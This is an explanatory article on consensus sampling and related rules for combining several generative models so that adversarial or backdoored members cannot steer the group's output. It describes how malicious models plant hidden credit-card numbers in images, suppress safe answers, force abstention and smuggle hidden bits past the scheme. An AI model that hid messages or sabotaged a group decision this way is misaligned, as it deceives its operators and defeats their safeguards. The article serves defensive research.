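# Reweighting model output distributions to limit the influence of individual models on a group decision

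## How do several models reach one output, and how can one of them sway it?

A generative model is a program that produces text, images or code in response to a request, called a prompt. Usually one model answers each prompt, but several can answer jointly. Each model assigns probabilities to the possible outputs, and a fixed rule turns these probabilities into a single output. Engineers have long combined predictors like this to improve accuracy. Newer work does it for safety, in the hope that a group can be reliable even when nobody can vouch for any particular member. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, compare the idea to replicated servers, which keep working when some machines fail, even though no one knows in advance which ones will.

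The comparison holds only if the rule limits how much damage a bad member can do. Plain averaging, the most obvious rule, does this rather poorly.

### The probability of a whole text

A language model builds text out of tokens, each a word or a piece of one. At every step it computes a probability for each token that could come next, given the text so far. A weighted random draw picks one, and the process repeats until the draw lands on a marker that ends the text. The probability of a complete text is therefore a product, which Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, write in essentially this form:

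p(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(y_T | y₁ … y_{T−1}) × p(end | y)

Here y is a text of T tokens and the vertical bar means "given". If a model gives the first token a probability of 0.5, the second 0.4 and the end marker 0.9, the two-token text has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18.

Products like this shrink quickly as a text gets longer. A text of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, so the figure for a long text means little on its own. Comparing different models' figures for the same text is more informative, but those figures can differ greatly for innocent reasons. A second model that gives each of those tokens 0.75 instead of 0.8 assigns the text a probability roughly 400,000 times smaller. A very low probability from one model may therefore come from sabotage or from a small difference in training that compounded over many tokens.

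A rule can combine the models after every token or only once a text is complete, with different results. Chan and colleagues show this with GPT-2, an early language model, under two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". They generated 200 continuations and scored each by multiplying its probabilities under the two prompts. Multiplying token by token favoured bland continuations such as "a great guy", because each word is likely enough under both prompts. Multiplying the probabilities of whole texts favoured "Carl Sagan". They also scored the same continuations under an explicit prompt for a physicist and author. The whole-text scores had a correlation of 0.958 with these scores, compared with 0.090 for the token-by-token scores. The safety methods discussed here work on whole outputs.

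### A group of five

A model group is a set of n models that answer the same prompt. The operator assumes that s of them are safe and that the other f = n − s may behave arbitrarily (Kalai and colleagues write k for n and a for f). An adversarial model may report any valid probability distribution, and an attacker chooses that distribution to do harm. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), the paper that introduced Reliable Consensus Sampling, calls such models "Byzantine", after the term for arbitrarily faulty machines in distributed computing. The operator does not know which models are safe or, in practice, how many are, so the chosen value of s can be wrong.

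The risk of a distribution is the probability that it produces an output from a given set of unsafe outputs. A model is safe if its risk is low, though not necessarily zero. Kalai and colleagues prove their bounds for every possible set of unsafe outputs, so nobody has to list those outputs or define harm.

Take five models and a prompt with three possible outputs. A and B are safe, U is unsafe.

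| Model | A | B | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Models 1 to 3 have risk 0, and models 4 and 5 have risk 1. Much of what follows uses each output's order statistics, which are its five probabilities sorted from smallest to largest. These are 0, 0, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 for both A and B, and 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 for U. Each output is sorted separately, so the same position can hold values from different models. For example, the third-smallest value comes from model 3 for A and from model 1 for B.

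### What averaging lets through

The mixture is the average of the models' distributions. A gets (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.3, B also gets 0.3, and U gets 0.4. Sampling from the mixture doesn't require calculating this average, because picking one of the five models at random and sampling from it gives the same result. Two of the five models are adversarial and always return U, so the group returns U 40% of the time, even though the other three never do.

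The problem is worse if the group returns the mixture's most probable output instead of drawing at random. It then returns U every time, because U has probability 0.4 and each acceptable answer has only 0.3. The safe models split their probability between two acceptable answers, while the attacker concentrates its probability on U. Real prompts have far more than two acceptable answers, so each one gets a smaller share of the safe models' probability.

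Kalai and colleagues ran a version of this with images. They used Janus-Pro-7B, an openly available model that generates pictures token by token, for all three sources. Two were ordinary, and the third hid a fictitious 20-digit credit card number in each picture. A mixture of the three returns a picture with a hidden number a third of the time, because one source in three hides them. The doctored pictures looked ordinary, yet a decoder recovered the complete number from all 150 of them, which shows why someone might want to combine probabilities instead of screening the outputs.

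An adversarial model has upward influence, the power to make an output more likely by giving it high probability, and downward influence, the power to make an output less likely by giving it low probability. In the example, if models 4 and 5 behave like model 2, the mixture is 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for U. If they instead put all their probability on U, their upward influence raises U from 0 to 0.4, and their downward influence lowers A and B from 0.5 to 0.3 each.

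The mixture puts a hard limit on both kinds of influence. A single model can add at most 1/n to the probability of any output, here 0.2, and A keeps at least the 0.3 that the three safe models contribute, whatever probabilities models 4 and 5 assign. These limits may be enough when the harm is a clumsy answer, but a one-in-five chance of planted malicious code for each compromised model is hard to accept.

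### Breakdown points

A standard statistical measure of this kind of fragility is the breakdown point, the share of bad inputs needed to move a summary, such as a mean or a median, arbitrarily far. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (Ke and Avella Medina, 2026) traces the idea to Hampel (1968) and its finite-sample version to Donoho and Huber (1983).

The mean and the median of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 are both 12. Replacing 14 with 1,014 raises the mean to 212 but leaves the median at 12. Replacing 13 with 1,013 as well still doesn't change the median. If an attacker replaces any two of the five numbers with any values, the median stays between the smallest and largest of the three unchanged numbers. An attacker who replaces three can set the median to any value.

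Authors count this in two ways. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, uses the largest share of bad inputs that a summary tolerates, which is zero for the mean and ⌊(n − 1)/2⌋/n for the median, or two in five here. Ke and Avella Medina use the smallest share that breaks the summary, which is one in five for the mean and three in five for the median. On either count, the mean has the lowest possible value. Among summaries that shift by the same amount as the data when all the data shift, the median has the highest possible value, about one half, as *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) notes.

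The mean of five probabilities always lies between 0 and 1, so it never breaks down in the literal sense. Ke and Avella Medina offer a version of breakdown that suits probabilities better. One can either choose a shift that would matter and find how many inputs an attacker must change to cause it, or choose the number of changed inputs and find the largest shift they can cause. If all five models give U probability 0, one changed model can raise the mean to 0.2 and two can raise it to 0.4. The median stays at 0 with one or two changed models, but three can raise it to 1.

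That suggests taking the median probability for each output instead of the average. In the example, the medians are 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for U. Dividing each by their sum, 0.8, gives a proper distribution of 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for U. Kalai and colleagues start from this rule and show that when a majority of models are safe, the median for any output lies between the lowest and highest probabilities that the safe models give it.

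However, rescaling can make a very unlikely unsafe answer certain. Suppose model 1 puts nearly all its probability on A, model 2 on B and model 3 on some third safe answer, and each leaves one chance in a million for U. The median for every safe answer is now 0 and the median for U is one in a million, so after rescaling U has probability 1. A majority of safe models therefore doesn't help if they never agree on an answer. Nobody knows an efficient way to sample from the median distribution, either. Consensus sampling, the method that Kalai and colleagues propose, avoids this sampling problem by using the average of the s smallest probabilities.

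### Linear and geometric averages

The mixture is a linear average: add the probabilities and divide. A geometric average multiplies the n probabilities for an output, takes the nth root, and rescales so that the results sum to one. Chan and colleagues place both in one family,

Φ(y) = (1/C) × (w₁p₁(y)^τ + … + wₙpₙ(y)^τ)^(1/τ)

where the w's are weights that sum to one and C is the rescaling constant. Setting τ = 1 gives the linear average, letting τ go to 0 gives the geometric one, and letting it go to minus infinity gives the minimum, a rule that keeps only the lowest probability for each output. The sign of τ matters a great deal. When τ is above zero, an output survives if any model gives it positive probability. At zero and below, a single zero from a single model vetoes it.

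The veto defends against U by removing it from the example, but it also removes A and B.

| Rule | Models 4 and 5 behave like model 2 | Models 4 and 5 put everything on U | Same attack, but each safe model gives U one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear average | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | about 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 |
| Median, rescaled | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | about 0.5, 0.5, 0.000001 |
| Geometric average | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | no output possible | 0, 0, 1 |
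| Minimum, rescaled | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | no output possible | 0, 0, 1 |

(Each cell gives the probabilities of A, B and U.)

In the third column, every output gets a zero from at least one model, so the geometric average is zero for all of them and can't be rescaled. In the last column, the safe models now give U a tiny probability, as a low-risk model might well do, while models 4 and 5 still give A and B zero. Only U is left, so rescaling turns a one-in-a-million output into a certainty. A single adversarial model could do this by giving both safe answers zero, even if it had almost no ability to raise U's probability directly.

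Rules that use only the models' lowest probabilities for each output all have some version of this weakness. Kalai and colleagues point out that at s = 1, where their rule reduces to the minimum, an adversary can force the group to return nothing. That is better than returning an output in U, but it still lets an attacker disable the system. According to *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, very low probabilities on a safe output also tilt consensus sampling towards unsafe ones at larger s. This is one of the paper's reasons for proposing a trace phase, which chooses among rejected candidates.

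When no member is hostile, the veto can help. Chan and colleagues combined pairs of models from the Llama, Qwen and Phi families, and pairs of prompts for a single model, on tasks that included database queries, school mathematics and word sorting. The product and the minimum generally beat the linear average. Part of the reason is that a mixture with equal weights is right exactly as often as its members are on average, so mixing a model that is 60% accurate with one that is 80% accurate gives 70% accuracy. These experiments included no adversary, so they give no reason to trust a product when one member is trying to sabotage it.

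### Limiting a model without losing what it knows

The odd model out, treated so far as a threat, is sometimes better informed than the others. Kostka and Chudziak (2026), in *Epistemically-Constrained Belief Harmonization*, argue that models in a group usually disagree because they have access to different information, not because of random noise. In their example, three models assess a proposed therapy. One can search current clinical trial registers, one relies on training data that are two years old, and one has a database of drug interactions but no outcome reports. A linear average blends their views into one distribution, but a median can discard information that only one of them could have found.

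Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may discard a superior answer. They regard this loss as unavoidable because "a lone 'genius' model could also be the malicious one". As an example, they cite Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the US standards body NIST adopted when it appeared to be the best-designed option. Years later, it came out that the National Security Agency had planted a backdoor in the generator.

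We cannot tell from the probabilities alone which case applies. Suppose U is the correct diagnosis, and only models 4 and 5 had the relevant trial in their training data. Every number in the example stays the same, but now the mixture gives the right answer 40% of the time and the median never gives it.

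## How does consensus sampling limit a model's weight?

Like the median, consensus sampling prevents a minority of models from raising an output's score above what the safe models give it. It adds an efficient way to sample and the option of returning nothing. That option matters because rescaling the medians into a full distribution turned a one-in-a-million answer into a certainty.

### What the median guarantees

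Kalai and colleagues put a number on the danger of rescaling. Take a majority of models that are safe and, for each output, write down the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Call the sum of these lowest probabilities the common mass, Δ. Identical models have Δ = 1, and models that never produce the same output have Δ = 0. Among models 1 to 3 in the five-model example, the lowest probabilities are 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for U, so Δ = 0.8. The rescaled median then satisfies

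risk of the median ≤ (sum of the safe models' risks) / Δ

The proof relies on each median lying between the safe models' lowest and highest probabilities. For an unsafe output, the median is therefore at most the sum of the safe models' probabilities for that output. Rescaling divides each median by the sum of the medians over all outputs, which is at least Δ.

Dividing by 0.8 raises the bound by only 25%. But when the three safe models prefer three different answers, Δ is one in a million and the bound comes to 3, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The operator can't tell which situation applies, because calculating Δ requires knowing which models are safe.

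### An idea from copyright

The way out came from work on a different problem. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, wanted to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted works in its training data. They split the data into two halves so that each work appears in only one of them, and train a model on each half. For any given work, one of the two models has never seen it. The combined model gives each output a probability proportional to the smaller of the two models' probabilities:

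p(y) = min{q₁(y), q₂(y)} / Z

Z is the sum, over all outputs y, of the smaller of q₁(y) and q₂(y). Since p(y) is at most q₁(y)/Z and at most q₂(y)/Z, the combined model reproduces a work at most 1/Z times as often as the model that never saw it. Suppose each model returns its own memorised text half the time and otherwise draws from a distribution that both have learned. Neither model returns the other's memorised text, so the minimum for both texts is zero. Z is then 1/2, and the combined model draws only from the shared distribution.

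If a work appears in up to m places in the data, Vyas and colleagues split the data into m + 1 parts instead, so at least one part lacks the work. They then take the minimum over all m + 1 models.

This is the case s = 1, in which the rule relies on a single safe model without knowing which one it is. Kalai and colleagues extend the rule to any s and to models under an attacker's control. The copyright setting has no attacker, because memorised text gets into a model by accident and nobody chooses a model's probabilities to block the others.

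If two models independently write the same text, returning it is reasonable even if one of them is malicious, because the other wrote it too. Long texts almost never match exactly, so consensus sampling compares the probabilities that the models assign to a text. A text from one model is acceptable if another model would have written it with nearly the same or a higher probability.

### The algorithm

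The operator chooses s and a maximum number of rounds, R. Each round works as follows:

1. Pick one of the n models at random and sample an output y from it. This is a draw from the mixture.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the n models gives y, and sort these n numbers.
3. Accept y with probability σ(y), the average of the s smallest numbers divided by the average of all n.
4. Return y if the draw accepts it. Otherwise discard y and start another round.

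After R rounds without an acceptance, the algorithm abstains by returning nothing. The acceptance probability never exceeds 1, because the average of the smallest numbers can't be higher than the average of all of them. Each round takes one sample and n probability calculations, and the algorithm needs no other access to the models.

If all models give y the same probability, the acceptance probability σ(y) is 1. If one model out of five gives y a probability of 0.5 and the other four give it 0.001, then with s = 3, σ(y) is 0.001/0.1008, or about 1%. The one high probability makes y much more likely to be drawn, but reduces its chance of being accepted correspondingly.

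These two effects cancel exactly. The chance that a round draws y and accepts it is

mixture(y) × σ(y) = average of the s smallest probabilities for y

because the mixture is also the denominator of σ. The s smallest probabilities therefore settle how often a round returns y, and the n − s largest drop out. For the five-model example with s = 3:

| Output | Mixture | Average of the three smallest | σ |
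|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.4/3 ≈ 0.133 | 4/9 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4/3 ≈ 0.133 | 4/9 |
| U | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The third column sums to the overlap, Z = 4/15, which is the chance that a round ends in acceptance. A round fails with probability 1 − Z = 11/15. Rounds are independent, so all R fail with probability (1 − Z)^R, or 39.4% for R = 3.

When a round does accept something, the chance that it is y is y's share of Z. This defines the consensus distribution:

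q*(y) = (average of the s smallest probabilities for y) / Z

The number of rounds affects how often the group answers but not the relative chances of the answers. Here q* is 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for U. With three rounds, the group returns A and B 30.3% of the time each, never returns U, and abstains the remaining 39.4% of the time. This abstention rate is close to the mixture's risk of 40% only by coincidence. With ten rounds, abstention falls to 4.5% and the risk is still zero.

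### Why the risk stays low

Each round returns y with a probability equal to the average of its s smallest values, so R rounds return it with at most R times that probability. Now add this up over all unsafe outputs. For each of them, the average of the s smallest values is no higher than the average over any fixed group of s models, and that includes the s safest. Therefore

risk of the group ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models

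Kalai and colleagues call this R-robustness. It holds for every prompt and every possible set of unsafe outputs, whatever the other models do. It doesn't require most of the models to be safe, or the safe models to agree on anything. If three safe models each have a risk of one in a million and R is 10, the group's risk is at most one in 100,000. That is worse than using any of the three alone, but doing so would require knowing which three are safe.

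Abstention matters in the case where the median failed, when models 4 and 5 put all their probability on U. The safe answers then all have an average of zero, so the algorithm can only accept U, whose average is still just one in a million. It draws U in about 40% of rounds and nearly always rejects it. After ten rounds, the probability that it has returned U is about one in 100,000. Otherwise, it returns nothing.

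The bound is a multiple of the safe models' risk, so it is of little use when that risk is substantial. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safety training, that might work on current models 5% of the time. Multiplying this by 10 gives a bound of 50%. They focus on harms that a good model would almost never produce by accident, such as a planted vulnerability in code or a secret message in a picture.

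The method also works better against backdoors than against jailbreaks. A backdoor is a hidden trigger trained into a model. The method assumes that s of the n models are safe, so an attacker would have to plant the same trigger in more than n − s of them to break that assumption. Some jailbreaks work on many models, including models from different developers, so a single prompt can leave fewer than s models safe.

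### Raising an output and suppressing it

An adversarial model can do very little to raise an output's probability. Suppose models 1 to 3 each give U a probability of one in a million. If models 4 and 5 give U zero, the average of its three smallest probabilities is about 0.33 in a million. If they give it probability 1 instead, the average rises to one in a million, three times as high, and they can't raise it further. In the mixture, the same change raises U's probability from 0.6 in a million to about 40%. In general, the probability that a round returns a given output is never higher than the average probability the safe models give it.

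A model can still pull an output's average down, because a very low probability always counts among the s smallest. If models 4 and 5 behave like model 2, the sorted probabilities for both A and B are 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. The three smallest average 0.467 for each output, so Z is 0.933 and all three rounds fail only 0.03% of the time. If models 4 and 5 instead put all their probability on U, the three smallest values for both A and B become 0, 0 and 0.4, and the abstention rate rises to 39.4%.

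A safe majority limits this. At most f of the n models can give y more than its s-th smallest probability, so any f + 1 safe models include at least one that gives y no more than that. Kalai and colleagues show that Z is therefore at least Δ/s, where Δ is now the common mass of the f + 1 safe models that agree most. If two of three models are safe and have a common mass of 0.2, Z is at least 0.1 and the chance of abstention is at most 0.9^R, which is 35% after 10 rounds and 0.5% after 50.

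In the five-model example, f + 1 is 3 and Δ is 0.8, so Z is at least 0.8/3 = 4/15. Models 4 and 5 bring Z down to exactly this value, so no attack by two models could make this group abstain more often. Without a safe majority, Z has no such lower bound, and the adversarial models can make the group abstain every time.

An attacker can also suppress outputs selectively. Suppose models 4 and 5 put all their probability on B. The three smallest probabilities still average 0.133 for A, but they now average 0.5 for B. B therefore makes up 79% of accepted answers and A 21%. Plain averaging would have given B 70% and A 30%, so these two models have more influence over which safe answer is chosen under consensus sampling.

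The same tilt underlies the objection in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* that suppressing safe outputs favours unsafe ones. Suppose the safe models give U a one in a million chance. U's share of accepted answers is then about 1.1 in a million if models 4 and 5 behave like model 2, and 3.75 in a million if they attack. The share more than triples, although the R-robustness bound still holds. How much this increase matters depends on how small the safe models' own risk was.

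### Choosing s and R

Changing s moves the algorithm between silence and plain averaging. For the same five models and three rounds:

| s | Z | Returns nothing | Returns U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.267 | 39.4% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.7 | 2.7% | about 35% |
| 5 | 1 | 0% | 40% |

Three of the models are safe, so s = 3 is the right setting, and the group is useless if s is lowered to 2. At s = 4 the guarantee still holds, but it compares the group with its four safest models. One of these always returns U, so their average risk is 25%, and three times that is 75%. The group's risk rises from zero at s = 3 to nearly that of the mixture at s = 4.

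R is easier to choose because raising it gradually reduces abstentions and gradually weakens the guarantee. The multiplier stays bounded as R grows, because the output distribution approaches q*, whose risk is at most 1/Z times the average risk of the s safest models. In the example, 1/Z is 3.75, so even unlimited rounds would not make the guarantee much worse than it is at R = 3. Setting R also limits the multiplier when Z is tiny and nobody has calculated it.

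### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

Kalai and colleagues also ask whether another way of combining the probabilities could do better. They compare rules that never abstain by the ratio of the probability a rule gives an output to the average probability that a set of s models gives it. A rule's worst case is the largest such ratio across all outputs and all sets of s models. Every set counts because the operator doesn't know which models are safe. No such rule can have a worst case below 1/Z, and q* is the only distribution that attains 1/Z.

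For any output, the ratio is largest for the set of s models that give that output the lowest probabilities. Those probabilities average Z × q*(y) by the definition of q*, so the ratio under q* is exactly 1/Z for every output that q* can return. Any other distribution must also add up to one, so it gives at least one output more probability than q* does, and the ratio for that output is above 1/Z. If Z is zero, no rule that always answers can guarantee a finite ratio.

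The example has a worst case of 3.75 under q*. The seemingly minor change to returning A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4 raises the worst case to 0.6/0.133 = 4.5. The mixture's worst case is infinite because it can return U, which some set of three models never returns.

Abstaining reduces these ratios proportionally, so a rule that answers half as often has ratios half as large. The output distribution of consensus sampling with R rounds is q* multiplied by the probability of an answer, so no other rule can have the same guarantee and abstain less, or abstain equally often and have a better guarantee. With three rounds in the example, the multiplier is 0.606 × 3.75 ≈ 2.3, somewhat below the R-robustness bound of 3.

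The theorem applies to operators who know only the probabilities. If an operator has good reason to trust model 1 more than model 5, some of the sets in the worst case become implausible, and a rule that uses this knowledge can do better. The theorem also doesn't count the loss when the lone dissenter was right.

### How much an attacker can smuggle out

An adversarial model may try to send a hidden message instead of causing a particular harm, for example by choosing among innocent-looking answers in a way only an accomplice can decode. Kalai and colleagues show that one answer can carry at most log₂(R + 1) bits of this hidden information.

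The proof replaces the algorithm with an equivalent procedure, which first draws R candidates from the s safe models alone. It then goes through them in order and accepts each with a probability equal to the sum of the s smallest probabilities that the n models assign to it, divided by the sum of the probabilities that the safe models assign to it. This ratio never exceeds 1, and the procedure returns every output exactly as often as consensus sampling does. The adversarial models can't influence what the candidates are, only which one is returned or whether the procedure abstains. That choice can be recorded as a number from 1 to R, or R + 1 for an abstention, which takes log₂(R + 1) bits.

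With R = 3 the limit is 2 bits, and with R = 15 it is 4. The 20-digit card number in the Janus-Pro-7B pictures amounts to about 66 bits, so at R = 15 an attacker would need at least 17 answers to extract it. Because the limit applies to each answer separately, it is a serious obstacle to leaking the number in a single picture but only a modest one for a system that answers thousands of prompts a day. When prompts vary, any answer reveals something about its prompt, so a further theorem limits only the information revealed beyond what the safe models' answers would reveal.

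### Accepting more often

Safe models can overlap very little, especially on long texts, and then the algorithm abstains almost always. Kalai and colleagues offer a slack parameter, L, which changes the acceptance probability to

min{1, 2^L × σ(y)}

With slack L, the risk multiplier becomes 2^L × R and the leakage limit rises by L bits. In the five-model example, L = 1 doubles σ for A and B to 8/9 and leaves it at zero for U. The chance of abstaining after three rounds falls from 39.4% to 10.2%. Six rounds without slack give the same guaranteed multiplier, but they take up to twice as long and end in abstention 15.6% of the time.

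Long texts would require a large L, and the formal guarantee would soon become meaningless. The argument for using a large L anyway is that the bound assumes an attacker who knows the safe models' probabilities. An attacker who doesn't know them may be unable to keep a harmful output's probability close enough to them for the output to pass.

The precedent is again the copyright work by Vyas and colleagues, who accepted an output from a model trained on all the data only if its probability was at most 2^k times its probability under each of the two half-data models. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, after adding many copies of two extra pictures, which made up about 2% of the training set. The full model reproduced both extra pictures, and each half-data model reproduced one. With k = 500, the filter rejected 3.5% of the full model's pictures, and none of 2,000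 accepted pictures was a copy.

Even a factor of 2^500 gave useful protection in this experiment, because the gap between the models' probabilities was far larger for memorised pictures than for ordinary ones, and the threshold fell between two clearly separate groups. Vyas and colleagues estimate that a model which had never seen a given picture would produce it exactly with a probability of around 2^−7680, which is still negligible when multiplied by 2^501. This is good evidence that generous slack can work against accidental memorisation, but weaker evidence for security, because nobody in the experiment was trying to place an output just below the threshold.

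### Tests with real models

Kalai and colleagues ran a synthetic experiment with three models and s = 2, using 20,000 trials per setting, enough to measure any rate to within about 0.7 percentage points. Such a simulation mainly checks the code, since the formulas for abstention and for q* are exact once the probabilities are known. Whether real models overlap enough has to be tested empirically.

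The image test, with 30 prompts, is closer to practice, but it favours the method because the two ordinary sources used the same underlying model and so agree more closely than separately trained models will. If these two sources had identical distributions and never produced a doctored picture, the formulas would give Z = 1/2 and a risk of zero at s = 2. The probability of abstaining would then halve with every round and reach about 0.1% after ten.

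Vyas and colleagues tested two pairs of language models. They trained the models in each pair separately, on disjoint parts of a collection of web text, and combined them with the minimum rule at every token. Each combination predicted text slightly better than either of its models, with a loss of 3.16 against 3.2 for the larger pair and 3.78 against 3.87 for the smaller pair (lower is better). Requiring agreement therefore need not make predictions worse. However, this was a token-by-token test, and small disagreements at each token multiply over a whole text.

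An independent test was much less encouraging. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model, to end every answer with a joke. They also trained each copy to show a different unwanted behavior. One began its answers with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:". Consensus sampling on whole answers, with only one model assumed safe and up to 64 attempts per request, abstained on all 64 requests. An answer that opens with one copy's prefix has almost no probability under the other copy, however similar the rest of their answers are. Rules that compared the models token by token removed the prefixes and mostly kept the jokes.

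In a second experiment, the two copies had picked up a hidden preference for pandas or eagles from training data that never mentioned either animal. Consensus sampling rarely abstained, but it let through more of the preference than a token-level rule that falls back on the original model when the copies disagree. Naming an animal is an ordinary answer that both copies give fairly often, so their outputs probably overlap enough for it to pass.

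Narang and colleagues conclude that consensus sampling avoids unwanted behaviour mainly by abstaining, and attribute this to the assumption that only one model is safe. Their first experiment was deliberately hard, since each copy showed its unwanted behaviour in almost every answer, leaving almost no clean text to agree on. Abstaining was the right response, because nearly all the rejected answers began with one of the two prefixes, and a rule that returned one of those answers instead would almost certainly have returned a prefix.

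## What happens in the trace phase?

Reliable Consensus Sampling never abstains. It runs the same R rounds as consensus sampling, and if every round ends in a rejection, the trace phase picks one of the rejected candidates to return. Consensus sampling rejects many safe outputs along with the unsafe ones, and the trace phase is an attempt to recover the safe ones.

Yu Cui and eleven colleagues proposed the method in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, a December 2025 preprint. The conference version appeared in July 2026 in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Its abstract differs only in adding a link to the code.

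### Two objections to consensus sampling

The paper argues against abstention because a model group has to do ordinary work such as mathematics, medical diagnosis and programming, where it would be unacceptable to return nothing. How convincing this is depends on the task. No diagnosis is often better than a wrong one, and an operator who receives nothing can still pass the prompt to a person. But few people would keep using a group that abstains on 39.4% of harmless requests, as the five-model example does under attack.

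Their other objection concerns adversarial models that give safe outputs very low probabilities. Write b(y) for the sum of the s smallest probabilities that the models give an output y, and α(y) for the sum of the n − s largest. The acceptance probability σ(y) depends on how b(y) compares with b(y) + α(y), so it is higher for whichever output has the larger ratio of b to α. To compare an unsafe output t with a safe output v, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* divides one ratio by the other:

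D = [b(t) / α(t)] ÷ [b(v) / α(v)]

If D is above 1, the unsafe output has the higher acceptance probability. An adversarial model that assigns v almost no probability lowers b(v), which raises D.

In the five-model example, let U be the unsafe output and A the safe one in D, and suppose that all five models give U a probability of one in a million. If models 4 and 5 otherwise behave like model 2, σ(A) is 0.933 and D is about 1.2. If they instead give A and B zero probability and put the rest of their probability on gibberish, σ(A) falls to 0.444 and D rises to 4.1.

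However, D is above 1 even when nobody attacks. All five models agree exactly on U's probability, so its acceptance probability, σ(U), is 1. This does little harm because only one round in a million draws U. Even after the attack more than triples U's share of accepted answers, that share is only a few in a million. The attack does far more damage by making rounds fail, and the trace phase handles the runs in which every round fails.

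### From rejected candidates to one answer

The operator chooses s and R as before. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Start with an empty list.
2. Run a round of consensus sampling. If it accepts its candidate y, return y and stop.
3. On rejection, store y together with σ(y) and begin the next round.
4. After R rejections, sort the stored candidates by σ, highest first.
5. Keep the first min(s, R) candidates as a shortlist.
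6. For each candidate on the shortlist, calculate the support score α(y), the sum of the n − s largest probabilities that the models give it.
7. Return the candidate with the highest support score.

Steps 1 to 3 are consensus sampling, except that the algorithm also records the acceptance probabilities during the rounds. Steps 4 to 7 are the trace phase, named after this record.

The shortlist removes nothing when R is no larger than s. With three rounds and s = 3, all three rejected candidates stay on the shortlist. With ten rounds, the shortlist drops the seven with the lowest σ, so the final choice is among the three candidates the models agreed on most.

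Whether a candidate came up once or five times, its support score in the trace phase is the same, so the phase is not a vote among the samples. The algorithm has no rule for ties. It returns only the text of the answer, so the user can't tell whether the answer passed the acceptance test. An operator could easily add a label to show which answers to check.

### Which probabilities count

The acceptance rule and the trace phase both start from an output's sorted probabilities but give them opposite weights. For five models and s = 3, the weights are:

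| Rule | Smallest | Second | Third | Fourth | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Draw and accept in one round | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Trace phase, α(y) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first row gives the chance that the mixture draws an output, and the second gives the chance that a round returns it. The last row gives a score for ranking candidates, so its weights don't need to sum to one.

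A round of consensus sampling ignores the n − s largest probabilities, which stops a minority from forcing an output through, whereas the trace phase ignores the s smallest, which stops a minority from blocking one. For A, the sorted probabilities under attack are 0, 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, where the zeros come from models 4 and 5. The support score is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. If models 4 and 5 behaved like model 2 instead, the sorted probabilities would be 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. The support score would still be 1.1, but b(A) would rise from 0.4 to 1.4.

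This works because there are more safe models than adversarial ones (s > f). The support score adds up n − s = f probabilities, so even if all f adversarial models give a safe output zero, the safe models can supply all f values. An attacker therefore can't lower an output's support score below the sum of the f highest probabilities that the safe models give it.

Some error in s is also tolerable. If model 3 also turned adversarial and gave A zero, the two largest values for A would still be 0.5 and 0.6. Consensus sampling would then never accept A, because A's three smallest probabilities would all be zero.

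The protection applies only to runs in which all R rounds fail. In every other run, the answer comes from the ordinary acceptance rule, so adversarial models can still shift the accepted answers from one safe output towards another. The protection is also limited when R is larger than s, because the shortlist comes first and depends on σ, which low probabilities do affect. An attacker may then be able to keep a safe candidate off the shortlist, however high its support score.

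### An attack spread over 100 outputs

Because the method ignores low probabilities but counts high ones in full, the result depends on how the adversarial models distribute their probability across outputs. Suppose models 4 and 5 each spread theirs evenly over 100 unsafe outputs. This could happen if both try to plant the same vulnerability in a program but write the surrounding code in many ways.

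| Output | Sorted probabilities | Mixture | σ | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.3 | 4/9 | 1.1 |
| B | 0, 0, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.3 | 4/9 | 1.1 |
| Each unsafe output | 0, 0, 0, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.02 |

The 100 unsafe outputs together still make up 40% of the mixture, but each has a tiny support score. If the three rounds draw an unsafe output, then A, then another unsafe output, the algorithm always rejects the unsafe ones and rejects A with probability 5/9. If it rejects A, the shortlist contains all three candidates, with support scores of 0.02, 1.1 and 0.02, and the trace phase returns A.

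The trace phase returns an unsafe output only if all three rounds drew one, which happens in 0.4³ = 6.4% of runs. All three rounds fail in 39.4% of runs, so the trace phase returns a safe output in 39.4% − 6.4% = 33% of runs.

| Rule | Safe answer | Unsafe answer | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, 3 rounds | 60.6% | 0% | 39.4% |
| Reliable Consensus Sampling, 3 rounds | 93.6% | 6.4% | 0% |
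| Consensus sampling, 10 rounds | 95.5% | 0% | 4.5% |
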